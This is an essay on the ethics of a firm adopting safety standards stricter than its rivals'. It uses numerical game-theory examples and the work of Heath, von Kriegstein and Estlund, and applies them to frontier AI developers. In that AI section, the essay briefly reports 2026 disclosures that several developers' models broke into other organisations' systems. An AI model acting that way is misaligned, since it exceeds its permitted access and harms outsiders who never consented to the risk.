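# Whether a firm should adopt stricter safety standards than its competitors

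## The question, the possible answers and an example in numbers

A safety standard sets how much risk a firm may leave in its products or operations, and how much testing and protection it has to pay for before it goes ahead. Standards can come from the law, trade bodies or the firm itself. A firm adopts a stricter standard unilaterally when it exceeds the standard its competitors meet, without waiting for them or for a law. A pledge to adopt a standard only if competitors do the same is not unilateral, and neither is obeying a new law that binds the whole industry at the same time.

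*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives two examples of how such a standard can put a company at a disadvantage. A company that caps the speed of its self-driving vehicles sells a safer product that performs less well. A company that refuses to build a certain kind of facial recognition system, because the system might undermine civil liberties, gives up the revenue. The paper notes that Microsoft asked for regulation that would make every company invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition. A firm in that position thinks a standard is right for the whole industry but expects that its rivals will not meet it unless forced to, and the question is what it should do in the meantime.

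### Four verdicts

Adopting the stricter standard alone may be required, in which case it would be wrong not to. It may be permitted but not required, so that the firm does no wrong either way. It may be supererogatory, meaning that it is good to do but goes beyond what duty demands. Or it may be wrong, for instance because the business the firm turns away goes to a rival with a more dangerous product.

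A supererogatory act is permitted, but it also does more good than anyone could demand. Some permitted choices, such as picking one of two equally good testing methods, have no special merit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), secular moral philosophy took up supererogatory acts only in 1958, when J. O. Urmson objected to the usual sorting of acts into obligatory, permitted and prohibited. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others does something far better than a merely permitted act, but nobody could have blamed him for not doing it.

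According to the encyclopedia, the formula "good to do, but not bad not to do" is too weak, because leaving out a supererogatory act can lead to a bad state of affairs. Likewise, when a firm skips a safety measure, people face a greater risk, which everyone would agree is bad, but this doesn't settle whether the firm acts wrongly.

Whether an organisation can go beyond its duty, which philosophers call supererogation, depends on whether the definition includes motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that governments are impersonal institutions that cannot have altruistic intentions or sacrifice themselves for anyone. One could say the same of a company, which also spends its owners' money. But if supererogation concerns only the act and its omission, a company can do more than it has to, whatever its managers' motives.

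If a firm is obliged to adopt the stricter standard even when no competitor does, employees, customers and neighbours can fairly blame it for not doing so. If adoption is good but not obligatory, they can praise a firm that adopts the standard but have no complaint against one that does not.

### Three firms and an accident that harms outsiders

In this example, three equal firms each have a 2% chance every year of an accident that would cost outsiders 1,000 million, so the expected harm from each firm is 20 million a year. A safety measure costing 8 million a year cuts the chance to 0.5% and the expected harm to 5 million. A firm that adopts the measure alone also loses 6 million in profit to its rivals, because its product comes out later or costs more. The table shows the results in millions a year, assuming that the two rivals split the 6 million equally and that the extra business doesn't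 change their own accident risk.

| | No firm adopts | One firm adopts | All three adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to outsiders | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Spending on the measure | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| Harm and spending together | 60 | 53 | 39 |
| Change in profit for each adopter | – | −14 | −8 |
| Change in profit for each non-adopter | 0 | +3 | – |

Adoption by all is worth its cost, because 24 million of spending prevents 45 million of harm. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year falls from about 5.9% to 1.5%. If only one firm adopts the standards, that chance still falls to 4.4%, and outsiders are spared 15 million in expected harm. The adopter's 6 million of lost profit is not a loss to society as a whole, because its rivals gain the same amount.

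Yet no firm gains by adopting the stricter standard. A firm that adopts it alone is 14 million worse off, and if all the firms adopt it, each is still 8 million worse off. The whole benefit goes to people who neither make nor buy the product. Economists call harm to such people a negative externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside the cars. A buyer may pay extra for her own safety but has less reason to pay for other people's.

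Suppose a court made each firm pay in full for its own accidents. A lone adopter would then save 15 million in expected damages and lose 14 million in costs and forgone profit, for a net gain of 1 million. Askell and colleagues give roughly this explanation for why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not all race to the bottom on safety. Because of regulation, liability and customers, these companies already bear much of the cost of their failures.

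### The same accident when the firms bear the cost

In the second version, the firms share the cost of any accident equally, whichever of them caused it. This could happen because they all pay into one insurance pool, or because one firm's accident frightens customers away from the whole industry. This version leaves out the 6 million of lost profit, which would only make adoption less attractive. The measure still prevents 15 million of expected harm at the firm that adopts it, but that firm bears only a third of the cost of its own accidents, so a firm that adopts alone pays 8 million to save itself 5 million. If all three adopt, each pays 8 million and saves 15 million.

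| | Neither rival adopts | One rival adopts | Both rivals adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm adopts | −3 | +2 | +7 |
| The firm does not adopt | 0 | +5 | +10 |

The figures show the firm's annual gain or loss in millions, compared with the case where no firm adopts the stricter standards. In every column, the firm is 3 million better off if it doesn't adopt them. All three firms reason this way, so none adopts and each gains 0, although each would gain 7 million if all three adopted.

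This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent. The defining feature is the order of the payoffs: holding out while the others cooperate (10 in the table) beats cooperation by all (7), which beats cooperation by none (0), which beats cooperating alone (−3). Game theorists say that holding out "dominates" because it has a higher payoff whatever the others do.

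The encyclopedia calls the arrangement a public goods game when there are three or more players and everyone shares the benefit equally. The dilemma arises whenever the measure costs more than the adopter's own share of the benefit but less than the total benefit, here between 5 million and 15 million. Merging two of the firms would not remove the dilemma, since each of the two remaining owners would save only 7.5 million for every 8 million it spent on one plant.

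A prisoner's dilemma is one kind of collective action problem, a situation in which each party does better by not contributing, though all would do better if all contributed. Another kind is easier to escape. Suppose thieves might steal a design that all three firms hold, so locking it up at one firm achieves nothing if another leaves its copy open. The measure still costs each firm 8 million, and each saves 15 million only if all three adopt it. A firm does best by adopting the measure if it expects both others to do so, for a gain of 7 million, and by staying out otherwise. Economists call this an assurance game, and philosophers often call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together.

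In an assurance game, a firm lacks confidence that its rivals will adopt. Let *p* be the chance it gives to both rivals adopting. Under the rule that Askell and colleagues use for such choices, adoption pays on average if 7*p* − 8(1 − *p*) is greater than 0, so *p* must be above 8/15, or about 53%. A credible announcement or an inspection could raise *p* above that level. In the prisoner's dilemma no value of *p* is high enough, because the firm would be 3 million better off holding out even if it were certain that both rivals would adopt. The payoffs themselves have to change, for example through a fine of more than 3 million for not adopting. Repeated dealings can partly change them, since a firm that holds out this year may find that its rivals retaliate next year. Askell and colleagues note that a dilemma played many times may come to resemble a stag hunt.

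### Why it matters who the victims are

The two versions call for different remedies. Where the firms bear the cost, they have a selfish reason to want a common standard, because each would gain 7 million from an agreement that held. Even two firms could each gain 2 million from an agreement without the third, though the third would gain 10 million without adopting the standard. Where outsiders bear the cost, the firms have no such reason. A common standard would cost each of them 8 million, so the pressure to adopt one has to come from the law, customers or the firms' own conscience. Cooperation between firms can also harm the public. A price war is a collective action problem for the sellers, as Askell and colleagues point out, and the public is better off if they fail to solve it.

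The first version becomes the second if each firm cares about harm to outsiders one third as much as it cares about its own money. Adoption by all is then worth 15 million to each firm and its own adoption 5 million, against a cost of 8 million, the same figures as in the second version. Such a firm sincerely wants the whole industry to adopt, but by its own values it still lacks sufficient reason to go first. A firm that gave outsiders full weight would count 15 million of harm prevented against 14 million of cost, and would adopt alone. So a chief executive who calls for a law but declines to act alone isn't necessarily a hypocrite, though the call may also show how little weight the firm gives to the people at risk.

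How well "our competitors do the same" excuses a firm's low standard also depends on who is harmed. In the second version, the others harmed are rivals that refuse to raise their own standards, so the firm treats them as they treat it. The excuse is weaker when outsiders are harmed, because they have made no such refusal. How much weaker is one of the main disputes in the ethics of competition.

### Frontier AI developers

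Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining, the first stage of training, as the longest and most expensive, and the one in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Developers also build safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with a cyberattack, or security measures that protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. A company can be stricter than its rivals by starting pretraining later, adding safeguards or writing a more demanding framework.

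The question already matters for these companies, partly because outsiders have been harmed. Among other incidents, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all made between July and September 2026, that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The harm was a clear externality. A much larger disaster would also hurt the developers and their customers, though Askell and colleagues warn that companies could still give it too little weight. The risks of frontier AI therefore lie somewhere between the two versions of the example.

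Competition is also close. US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In November 2026 he announced that the company would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and he has an interest in making that sacrifice look large. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical commentary, reports that Anthropic also warned investors, in the filing for its stock market listing, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". That slowdown corresponds to the 6 million in the example. Its size is uncertain. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers because they can build on the leader's research, and in such cases a cautious firm loses less.

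Developers already distinguish the standards they will meet alone from those they will not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but said that common limits on the pace of progress need industry-wide coordination. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time.

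Where that line should run depends first on whether a standard that is right for an industry also binds a single firm in it, and whether strict standards are too utopian to bind anyone. It also depends on whether a firm is excused because its rivals do less. That turns partly on two factual questions: how much of the benefit survives when business passes to less careful competitors, and whether those competitors end up copying the stricter firm. The law also removes some options and protects others. All of this has to be settled before deciding which of the four verdicts fits what frontier developers have done, and how a firm should word a commitment it may later want to withdraw.

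## The difference between a justified standard and a duty to meet it

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes distinguished two ways a moral rule can bind a person. His laws of nature, such as keeping one's promises, always bind a person's intentions (*in foro interno*, in the inner court of conscience), so everyone must want people to follow them. They bind a person's acts (*in foro externo*, in the outer court) only where following them would not make him prey to people who don't.

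In *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, Silver and Garofalo apply Hobbes's idea to companies. The danger he describes arises in the state of nature, where no authority can make everyone keep the rules. Silver and Garofalo explain that this is a relation between particular parties. In a civil war, soldiers share an authority with their own side but not with the enemy. Competing firms are subject to courts and police, so none needs to arm itself against its rivals. But no authority enforces a safety standard stricter than the law, so for that standard the firms are in a position much like the one Hobbes describes.

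Each of the three equal firms in the earlier example could spend 8 million a year to spare outsiders 15 million of expected harm. On Hobbes's view, each must want all three to adopt the measure, but no firm has to adopt it alone if that would ruin the firm. Whether a loss of 14 million a year would ruin a lone adopter depends on how much it earns. Hobbes's exemption also may not fit this case, because the people left at risk are outsiders, who aren't preying on anyone.

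His distinction is useful even to someone who rejects the exemption. A standard is justified if there is good reason for every firm in the industry to meet it, which one judges by comparing an industry where all firms meet it with one where none does. A firm has a duty to meet the standard if it would act wrongly by not doing so in its actual circumstances. Judging that requires asking what the firm's compliance would cost and achieve while its rivals carry on as they are.

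A firm may have no duty to meet a justified standard alone, and the lack of such a duty doesn't show that the standard is too strict. In the example of the stolen design, all three firms should lock up their copies, but one that does so alone spends 8 million for nothing. A firm can also have a duty to meet a standard that isn't justified for the industry, for instance because it promised its neighbours it would or because the law requires it. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures*, sees good reason to obey even a bad law, provided that it is legitimate and not grossly unjust.

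### How Heath derives duties that go beyond the law

The philosopher Joseph Heath tries to derive the duties of a single firm from the reasons for regulating markets. The main idea of his theory, the market failures approach, is that firms should not profit from the market failures that ideal regulation would remove. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), he starts by asking why society allows competition at all.

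The question is harder than it looks, because much of everyday morality exists to prevent collective action problems. For example, subway passengers are all better off if nobody leaves newspapers behind, although each would rather not carry his own to a bin. Competition creates such a problem on purpose. If every runner trains three hours a day, a less talented one has a reason to train four, and then the others have to match her. The most talented runner still wins, but all of them have worked harder. Sellers in a price war are in the same position, and antitrust law even forbids them to agree to stop.

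Heath argues that managers may pursue profit because, under the right conditions, doing so makes the economy more efficient, which benefits other people. Buyers pay less, more mutually beneficial trades take place, and prices reflect how scarce things are. Economists call an outcome Pareto-efficient if no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that a perfectly competitive market reaches such an outcome. Managers don't have to aim at efficiency themselves, just as footballers don't have to aim at entertaining the crowd.

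Those conditions include that there are no externalities and that sellers know nothing about the product that buyers don't. No real market meets them all, and where a market falls short, a firm can make money without giving society the benefit that justified the competition. Heath's example is an outbreak of lead poisoning in Hungary in 1994. Manufacturers had been improving the colour of their paprika by mixing in ground-up old paint, much of which contained lead. Buyers couldn't tell, and honest makers came under pressure to do the same. Officials eventually had to pull all the paprika in the country from the shelves. The usual defence of profit-seeking doesn't cover profits of this kind, so Heath concludes that firms are not entitled to seek them.

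Regulation prevents many such practices but not all. Heath calls the law a blunt instrument and says some harmful practices remain legal because a ban would cost too much to enforce or because legislators haven't yet passed one. In those cases the reason for a ban still holds, and he thinks it gives the firm a moral duty to avoid the practice.

Heath's book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) holds that firms may use only strategies "that would be permissible under conditions of perfect competition", a test Rauterberg quotes in his review, *The Corporation's Place in Society*. The test rules out deceiving customers about quality and putting up barriers to new competitors. Heath's most general rule is that firms must not exploit market failure, which includes not shifting costs onto outsiders through pollution or threats to their safety. He also requires firms to obey the spirit of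 regulations as well as the letter, even where the fine is cheaper than compliance, and not to hunt for loopholes. They may not lobby against rules that would correct a market failure, as American carmakers did when they fought mandatory seat belts.

In *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*, Baily (2024) argues that competition has no morality of its own and that traditional moral norms can accommodate it. Whether Baily is right matters little for safety standards, because everyday morality also condemns exposing strangers to serious risks that one could avoid at little expense.

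### Ethics as self-regulation

Norman (2011), in *Business Ethics As Self-Regulation*, makes a related proposal to justify duties beyond the law with the concepts that economists, lawyers and political scientists use to design regulations. Von Kriegstein sums up the idea as a duty to follow the rules that regulators would enact if they could get things right. One advantage is that it separates what a firm must do from the many things it would be nice for it to do. Norman also accepts that there are good reasons to regulate other than efficiency, and he points out that some profits from market failure are harmless. A patent, for example, gives an inventor a temporary monopoly so that she can recover her costs.

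But a regulator and a firm acting alone face different choices. A regulator who imposes the safety measure binds all three firms, so each pays 8 million and none loses customers. The regulator can also inspect the plants and fine a firm that cheats. A firm that regulates itself has none of this protection. So if a wise regulator would impose a standard, that is strong evidence that the standard is justified, but weaker evidence that one firm has to meet it alone.

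The reason there is no law also matters. If the industry blocked it, or the legislature was slow, the absence of a law doesn't weaken the case for the standard. If inspections would cost too much, a firm that knows its own plant may still have to comply, because it can do so without being inspected. But if a competent regulator found that the measure would prevent less harm than it cost, the standard isn't justified on grounds of efficiency, and a self-regulating firm has no such standard to follow.

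### What Heath's approach requires of the three firms

In the example, a firm that goes without the measure saves 8 million by leaving outsiders with 15 million of extra expected harm, which clearly exploits a market failure. Adoption is also worth its cost one firm at a time. Each firm that adopts lowers the total of expected harm and spending by 7 million, from 60 million with no adopters to 39 million with all three. A lone adopter therefore achieves a third of the reduction that the whole industry could.

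Lone adoption isn't a Pareto improvement, however, because the adopter is 14 million worse off. Rauterberg argues that Heath's theory fits better with a looser test, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, which requires only that the winners gain enough to be able to compensate the losers. Lone adoption passes this test. Outsiders gain 15 million, so they could pay the adopter its 14 million and keep 1 million, and the rivals gain another 6 million. But nobody actually pays the adopter, so its owners can fairly ask why they should bear the loss. The efficiency calculation alone doesn't answer that question. The better answer is that they were never entitled to the money they saved by leaving other people at risk.

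Heath takes competitive pressure more seriously than many moralists do. He observes that a surgeon who performs unnecessary operations gives other surgeons no reason to do the same, but an athlete who takes steroids puts every other athlete at a disadvantage. Still, he holds that a firm must always "take the high road", even when its rivals don't comply, and that their misconduct is at best an excuse, "never a justification". Silver and Garofalo explain that someone with a justification has not acted wrongly, while someone with an excuse has acted wrongly but should not be blamed for it.

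So for Heath, a firm still has the duty when its rivals don't comply, though it may not be to blame for failing to meet it. He adds that his rules are so demanding that competition would probably keep any corporation from following all of them in the near term, and he calls the result an ideal. This is awkward to say about duties, and critics have taken it up. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, rejects the approach for real markets, and Endörfer and Larue, in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, find it either too demanding for such markets or not demanding enough.

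Other philosophers think rivals' conduct can change the duty itself. Kavka, in *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right*, argues that other people's violations can make it permissible to break a moral rule to avoid an unfair disadvantage, though only under quite restricted conditions. Silver and Garofalo report that Green also sees agents in Hobbes's state of nature as justified, and they find Hobbes himself unclear on the point. If Heath is right, a firm that skips the measure under pressure still owes something to the people it puts at risk, and it should adopt the measure as soon as the pressure lets up. If the rivals' conduct makes skipping it permissible, those people have no complaint against the firm.

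### Whether the duty falls on managers or shareholders

A firm acts through its managers, who spend other people's money. Von Kriegstein accepts most of the market failures approach but thinks Heath assigns its duties to the wrong people. Heath treats these duties as part of a professional code for managers, like those of doctors and lawyers. On his account, society needs professions where clients can't judge the work they pay for and so have to trust the person who does it. Shareholders are in that position with managers, which explains why managers owe them loyalty, but not why managers owe anything to the public, who didn't hire them.

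Von Kriegstein's solution starts with the shareholders. They are the ones who seek their own gain in the market, so they must seek it in ways that fit the reasons for having a market. Managers then inherit the duty through what the business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster called the *nemo dat* principle, that one may not hire someone to do what it would be wrong to do oneself. If the corporation is an entity separate from its shareholders, von Kriegstein adds, the duty falls on the corporation and passes from it to the managers.

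In von Kriegstein's version, loyalty covers only the shareholders' legitimate interests, so an executive can't use it to excuse her failure to adopt the measure. The chief executive of one of the three firms might say that she would have liked to adopt it but owed it to the shareholders to avoid a loss of 14 million. In Heath's version, she could claim that two duties conflicted and she had to break one. Von Kriegstein sees no conflict, and an executive who pleads loyalty is in effect claiming that her shareholders don't care whether she does wrong in their name. He thinks this is usually false, and that where it is true she has a reason to resign.

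Rauterberg is less hopeful. He expects shareholders to replace managers who sacrifice profit, and he criticises Heath for trying to reform managers without reforming owners. If shareholders do behave this way, the duty is harder to carry out, but that doesn't show that there is no duty. Von Kriegstein also mentions a simpler view, on which the duties apply to everyone who takes part in the market. That view seems sufficient for safety, because owners and managers both help to create the risk and neither can escape responsibility by blaming the other.

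### From a justified standard to a duty to act now

Even if a safety standard is justified, a firm plausibly has a duty to meet it now only if four conditions hold. The firm must be able to comply, the cost must be tolerable, compliance must have some effect, and rivals' conduct must not have released the firm from the duty.

A firm has a duty to meet a standard only if it is able to, but real inability is rare. *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* describes a small business that takes much of its income in cash and competes with firms that hide part of theirs from the tax authorities. If margins are slim, paying its taxes in full may force the business to close, but the owner can still pay them. Similarly, any firm can keep an unsafe product off the market. When a firm says it cannot meet a standard, it usually can, but at a high cost. The exceptions are standards that no firm can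 meet alone. An AI developer, for example, can limit its own pace but not the industry's, and Anthropic likewise separates its own plans from its advice to the industry.

Cost is more complicated, because the standard's justification already includes some of it. Of the lone adopter's 14 million, 8 million is the price of the measure, which each firm would pay even if all three adopted it. The other 6 million comes from the rivals' conduct. A firm can therefore cite competition as a reason to avoid only the 6 million, and it needs a different argument to avoid the 8 million.

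How much a firm must bear also depends on what kind of duty it has. People may usually decline to help strangers if they would ruin themselves by helping, but they may not poison strangers to stay in business. A paprika maker that can't survive without adding lead paint has to close. Leaving out the safety measure is closer to poisoning than to declining to help, because the firm's own plant creates the danger. It isn't quite the same, since even a careful plant has a 0.5% chance of an accident and nobody thinks it must shut down for that. Von Kriegstein accepts the excuse of competition only where the pressure seriously threatens the firm's viability, and he doubts that it does in most industries. A firm that earns 100 million a year can tolerate the measure's annual cost of 14 million, but one that earns 10 million would lose 4 million a year and eventually fail. Even then, the cost may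 excuse the firm without making it right to leave outsiders at risk.

Some standards exist only to bring about a result, and a firm has a duty to meet them only if its compliance would help to do so. If other firms leave their copies of a design unsecured, a firm that locks up its own protects nobody, so it is hard to see why it should have to. Other standards protect people from being wronged, and a firm can have a duty to meet these even if its compliance would not change the outcome. A seller who lies to a customer wrongs her even if the next seller would have told her the same lie.

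Most safety standards are at least partly about results, and this causes a difficulty for Heath. Suppose that when one firm adopts the standard alone, the business it loses makes its rivals' plants busier and adds 10 million to the expected harm there. Harm and spending together would then rise from 60 million to 63 million, although adoption by all three firms would still bring them down to 39 million. Heath himself cites the theory of the second best, which explains such cases. Once a market departs from one of the conditions of perfect competition, nobody can presume that meeting the others will make it more efficient. He uses the theory against people who think that markets make morality unnecessary, but it also weakens the inference that one firm has a duty to follow a rule because the rule would be efficient if everyone followed it. The firm could reply that it owes safety first to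 the people near its own plant, who are still 15 million better off. Whether that reply works depends on whether the duty is to avoid endangering particular people or to reduce the total harm.

The remaining condition is release through rivals' conduct. Much of its apparent force comes from cost and effect, because rivals who don't comply take the adopter's customers and may do more harm with the extra business. To test whether release matters apart from these, suppose that customers never switch. The firm then pays 8 million and prevents 15 million of harm whatever its rivals do. Its managers might still complain that it is unfair for the firm to pay when its rivals don't. If that complaint has no force, release isn't a separate condition. If the complaint does have force, it rests on the idea that a firm owes only its fair share of a common effort, which needs its own argument.

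A firm that fails one of these tests still has obligations. Von Kriegstein accepts "everyone else does it" as a defense only if the firm tries to change the situation, first by working out a common standard with its competitors and, if that fails, by alerting the government. At the very least, it must not lobby against effective regulation. These requirements give some practical content to Hobbes's claim that the rule always binds one's intentions. A law that bound all three firms would cost each of them 8 million, but none would lose customers to a rival, so a firm that cites competition as its reason for not acting alone can't cite it to oppose the law.

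## The objection that strict standards are utopian

People in business tend to call a standard utopian if it requires more than firms are likely to do. Heath's critics mostly use other words. Steinberg calls his approach inapplicable in a non-ideal world, and Endörfer and Larue call it overdemanding. Moriarty (2020), in *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach*, finds that Heath's approach in its current form has little relevance to real business. He comes closest to calling it utopian when he compares Heath with John Rawls, who called his own theory of justice "realistically utopian" because people could live by it under favourable but possible conditions. Moriarty thinks Heath's approach is unrealistic even in that generous sense.

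Calling a strict standard utopian can mean that it comes from a theory of perfect markets, which don't exist. It can also mean that firms are unwilling to meet the standard, so it has no effect on what they do, or that a firm that met it would go out of business. A good answer to one of these objections may not answer the others.

### Rules taken from a perfect market

Real markets never meet all the conditions of perfect competition from which Heath derives a firm's duties. In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that a market doesn't always become more efficient as it meets more of those conditions. Heath himself cites the theory of the second best, which rests on their proof.

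Suppose one company makes a chemical for four possible customers, who each want one batch and value it at 12, 10, 8 and 6 million respectively. A batch costs 5 million to make and does 4 million of damage to people downstream, which the company doesn't pay for. This market has two faults, a monopoly and an externality. The company charges everyone the same price and earns the most by charging 10 million and selling two batches. Those batches are worth 22 million to the buyers, cost 10 million to make and do 8 million of damage, so society gains 4 million. The table shows what happens if a government corrects one fault or both.

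| | Price (millions) | Batches sold | Net gain to society (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both faults remain | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Competitors enter, but nobody pays for the damage | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| The monopolist has to pay for the damage | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Competitors enter and all pay for the damage | 9 | 2 | 4 |

Competition alone would drive the price down to 5 million. All four customers would then buy, including two who value a batch at less than the 9 million it costs once the damage is counted. If the monopolist instead has to pay for the damage, it earns most by selling a single batch at 12 million, and the second customer goes without a batch worth more than its full cost. Correcting either fault alone makes society worse off because the monopolist's high price was already limiting pollution, and with these figures the two faults happen to cancel out exactly.

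Steinberg builds his argument on this result. The conditions of perfect competition don't hold, and when some of them fail, satisfying as many of the others as possible doesn't produce the most efficient outcome. He concludes that Heath's approach yields no substantive ethical guidelines. Heath accepts both premises, but they don't support such a strong conclusion. They show that a manager can't find out what to do simply by copying firms in a perfect market. She may still be able to find out another way. In the chemical example, she can tell from the figures for that market. If each batch did 9 million of damage instead of 4 million, the monopoly would cost society 6 million on balance, and making it pay for the damage would end both the production and the loss.

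Heath's reply is similar. Moriarty explains that Heath gives up on sweeping rules and treats the conditions of perfect competition as heuristics that suggest where a firm is probably making money illegitimately. Proving it requires studying the particular market. Heath also suggests reasoning from the bottom up. On this approach, because every voluntary exchange benefits both sides, a firm should look for such gains and avoid wasting resources that could meet people's needs.

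Moriarty answers that price-fixing passes this test. Two sellers who agree on a high price both gain from it, and their customers gain too, or they wouldn't buy. Yet Heath's rules forbid the agreement. If Heath says that price-fixing harms society as a whole, he faces the problem of the second best again, because in a market with many other faults, one more might help. Heath could still say that his rules usually lead to better results than any others. Moriarty accepts that this might be true but finds no evidence for it, and he thinks someone would have to test the rules one at a time. Some might fail. For example, if investment analysts had to tell their trading partners everything they knew, they would have little reason to find anything out.

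Moriarty sees two ways to repair the approach. A firm could do whatever actually makes the economy more efficient. But then Heath's rules are only stopgaps until there is better evidence, and the theory becomes an ordinary form of consequentialism, the view that whether an action is right depends on its results. Or the firm could follow the rules whatever the results, but then the rules have no justification.

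The first repair does little to weaken the case for a safety standard, because the people at risk don't care whether the argument that protects them is distinctive. The case for the measure in the three-firm example rested on comparing 60 million of harm and spending with 39 million, and it didn't require perfect competition. But it did assume that extra business wouldn't make the rivals' plants more dangerous, and the theory of the second best is a good reason to check such assumptions. Anyone who proposes a standard has to say what it would do in the actual market, with the faults that nobody is going to correct.

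### What a firm can be expected to know

Endörfer and Larue also object that if Heath wants full efficiency, he is asking firms to act on information they can't have. They describe a firm that cuts its costs by dumping toxic by-products into a river, which harms the health of its customers downstream. Heath's rule to minimise negative externalities seems to mean that the firm should stop. But the efficient amount of pollution may be above zero, if dumping some of the waste makes the product cheaper and the customers would rather have the lower price. To find the right amount, the firm would have to know how much its customers mind the pollution, and only a perfectly competitive market would reveal that.

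If Heath requires only that deals benefit both sides, Endörfer and Larue think he asks too little. A monopolist's customers are better off with an overpriced product than without it, so the monopolist could keep overcharging. A deal that benefits buyer and seller can also hurt someone else by moving prices. Endörfer and Larue argue that this can happen even in a perfect market, where a grower of red apples may starve because buyers switch to a new blue variety. No market failure has occurred, so Heath's rules give nobody a reason to prevent the grower's starvation.

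Heath maintains that his demands can't be too onerous in principle, since they only describe how a capitalist economy is supposed to work. This doesn't help a firm that lacks the information it needs to meet them. His work on ideal theory, the study of which rules would be right if everyone followed them, contains a better reply. Heath proposes a series of rules, which he calls an "n-best" framework, instead of one ideal and one fallback. If complying with the best rules poses serious problems, one works out the next best, and so on. A firm that can't calculate the efficient amount of pollution would get a simpler rule to follow. Endörfer and Larue object that Heath doesn't say which problems justify another step down. After enough steps, the rules might permit business as usual.

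One way to limit how far standards are lowered is to ask why firms fail to comply. Ignorance justifies a simpler rule, because nobody can act on facts they don't have, but it is much less clear that a firm's reluctance to spend money justifies an easier one.

The objection about knowledge is also weaker against a particular safety measure than against a rule to pollute by exactly the right amount. A firm can see that one improvement is worth having without knowing the best possible level of safety. The measure in the three-firm example would be worth its cost even if the true benefit were only a little over half the estimate. This margin for error disappears when nobody can estimate the risk even roughly. If a frontier developer can't tell whether a model has one chance in a hundred of causing a disaster or one in ten thousand, it can't show either that an expensive safeguard is efficient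 or that leaving it out is.

Endörfer and Larue designed their own proposal to be less demanding than Heath's. It lets firms make any mutually beneficial deal, provided that they don't discriminate on grounds such as race or sex and don't exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. The harm from accidents in the three-firm example seems clearly foreseeable and significant, so even this less demanding proposal would probably not let a firm leave out the measure.

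### Standards that firms are unwilling to meet

The political philosopher David Estlund calls the fear of asking too much of people "utopophobia", which is also the title of his 2020 book. Most philosophers accept that people ought to do only what they can do. Critics of demanding theories often use this principle to argue that since people are selfish and won't comply, these theories require the impossible. Estlund rejects the inference from "won't" to "can't". On his account, a person can do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. If she could succeed in this sense but never tries, she is unwilling, and that doesn't release her from the obligation.

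Estlund imagines people queuing up for a moral opinion on their behaviour. The first man says that he is selfish and can't bring himself to act otherwise. Few people would accept this as an excuse, and it doesn't become a better one because everybody behind him says the same. So a theory isn't refuted when people fail to live up to it, however many do. If all three firms refuse to spend 8 million on the measure, that doesn't show that the measure is too much to ask. Likewise, if the leading frontier developers could slow down at any time, as the Associated Press reported, a prediction that none of them will is no argument against a standard that requires them to.

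Estlund's argument doesn't defend Heath against Moriarty, however, because Moriarty objects that Heath's conditions are impossible, not that people are unwilling to meet them. Rawls also assumed that nearly everyone would follow his principles, and Moriarty accepts this as realistic enough because people could follow them. But nobody could give every buyer perfect information or let labour and capital move without friction. A safety measure that a firm can buy and install is quite different from those conditions.

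A critic might grant all this and still ask what use a standard is if nobody will meet it. Moriarty recounts a dispute about this between the philosophers Amartya Sen and John Simmons. Sen argues that one can improve things without an ideal, just as one can tell which of two nearby mountains is higher without knowing which is the highest in the world. Simmons replies that people who eventually want to reach the highest peak need to know where it is. Moriarty thinks each is partly right.

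The three firms illustrate both points. We don't need an ideal to see that a total of 53 million in harm and spending with one adopter is better than 60 million with none. But if the aim is for all three to adopt, the first firm has a reason to choose a measure that its rivals could copy and an inspector could check, even if another measure would work slightly better at its own plant.

How people will actually behave still matters in deciding what to do. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe a Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a certain book. He could accept the invitation and write the review, but if he accepts, he will in fact never write it. Accepting and writing the review is the best thing he can do, but accepting and not writing it would be worse than letting someone else do it, so it is at least doubtful that he should accept. Similarly,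 a firm may have a duty to adopt a costly standard and keep to it, and still do harm by announcing the standard if it will drop it in the first bad year, after others have come to rely on it.

### Whether a firm facing ruin is unable to comply

If competition would destroy a firm that adopted strict standards, it is harder to say whether the firm is unable to adopt them or merely unwilling. The honest owner of the cash business in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* can pay her taxes, but perhaps she can't pay them and stay in business.

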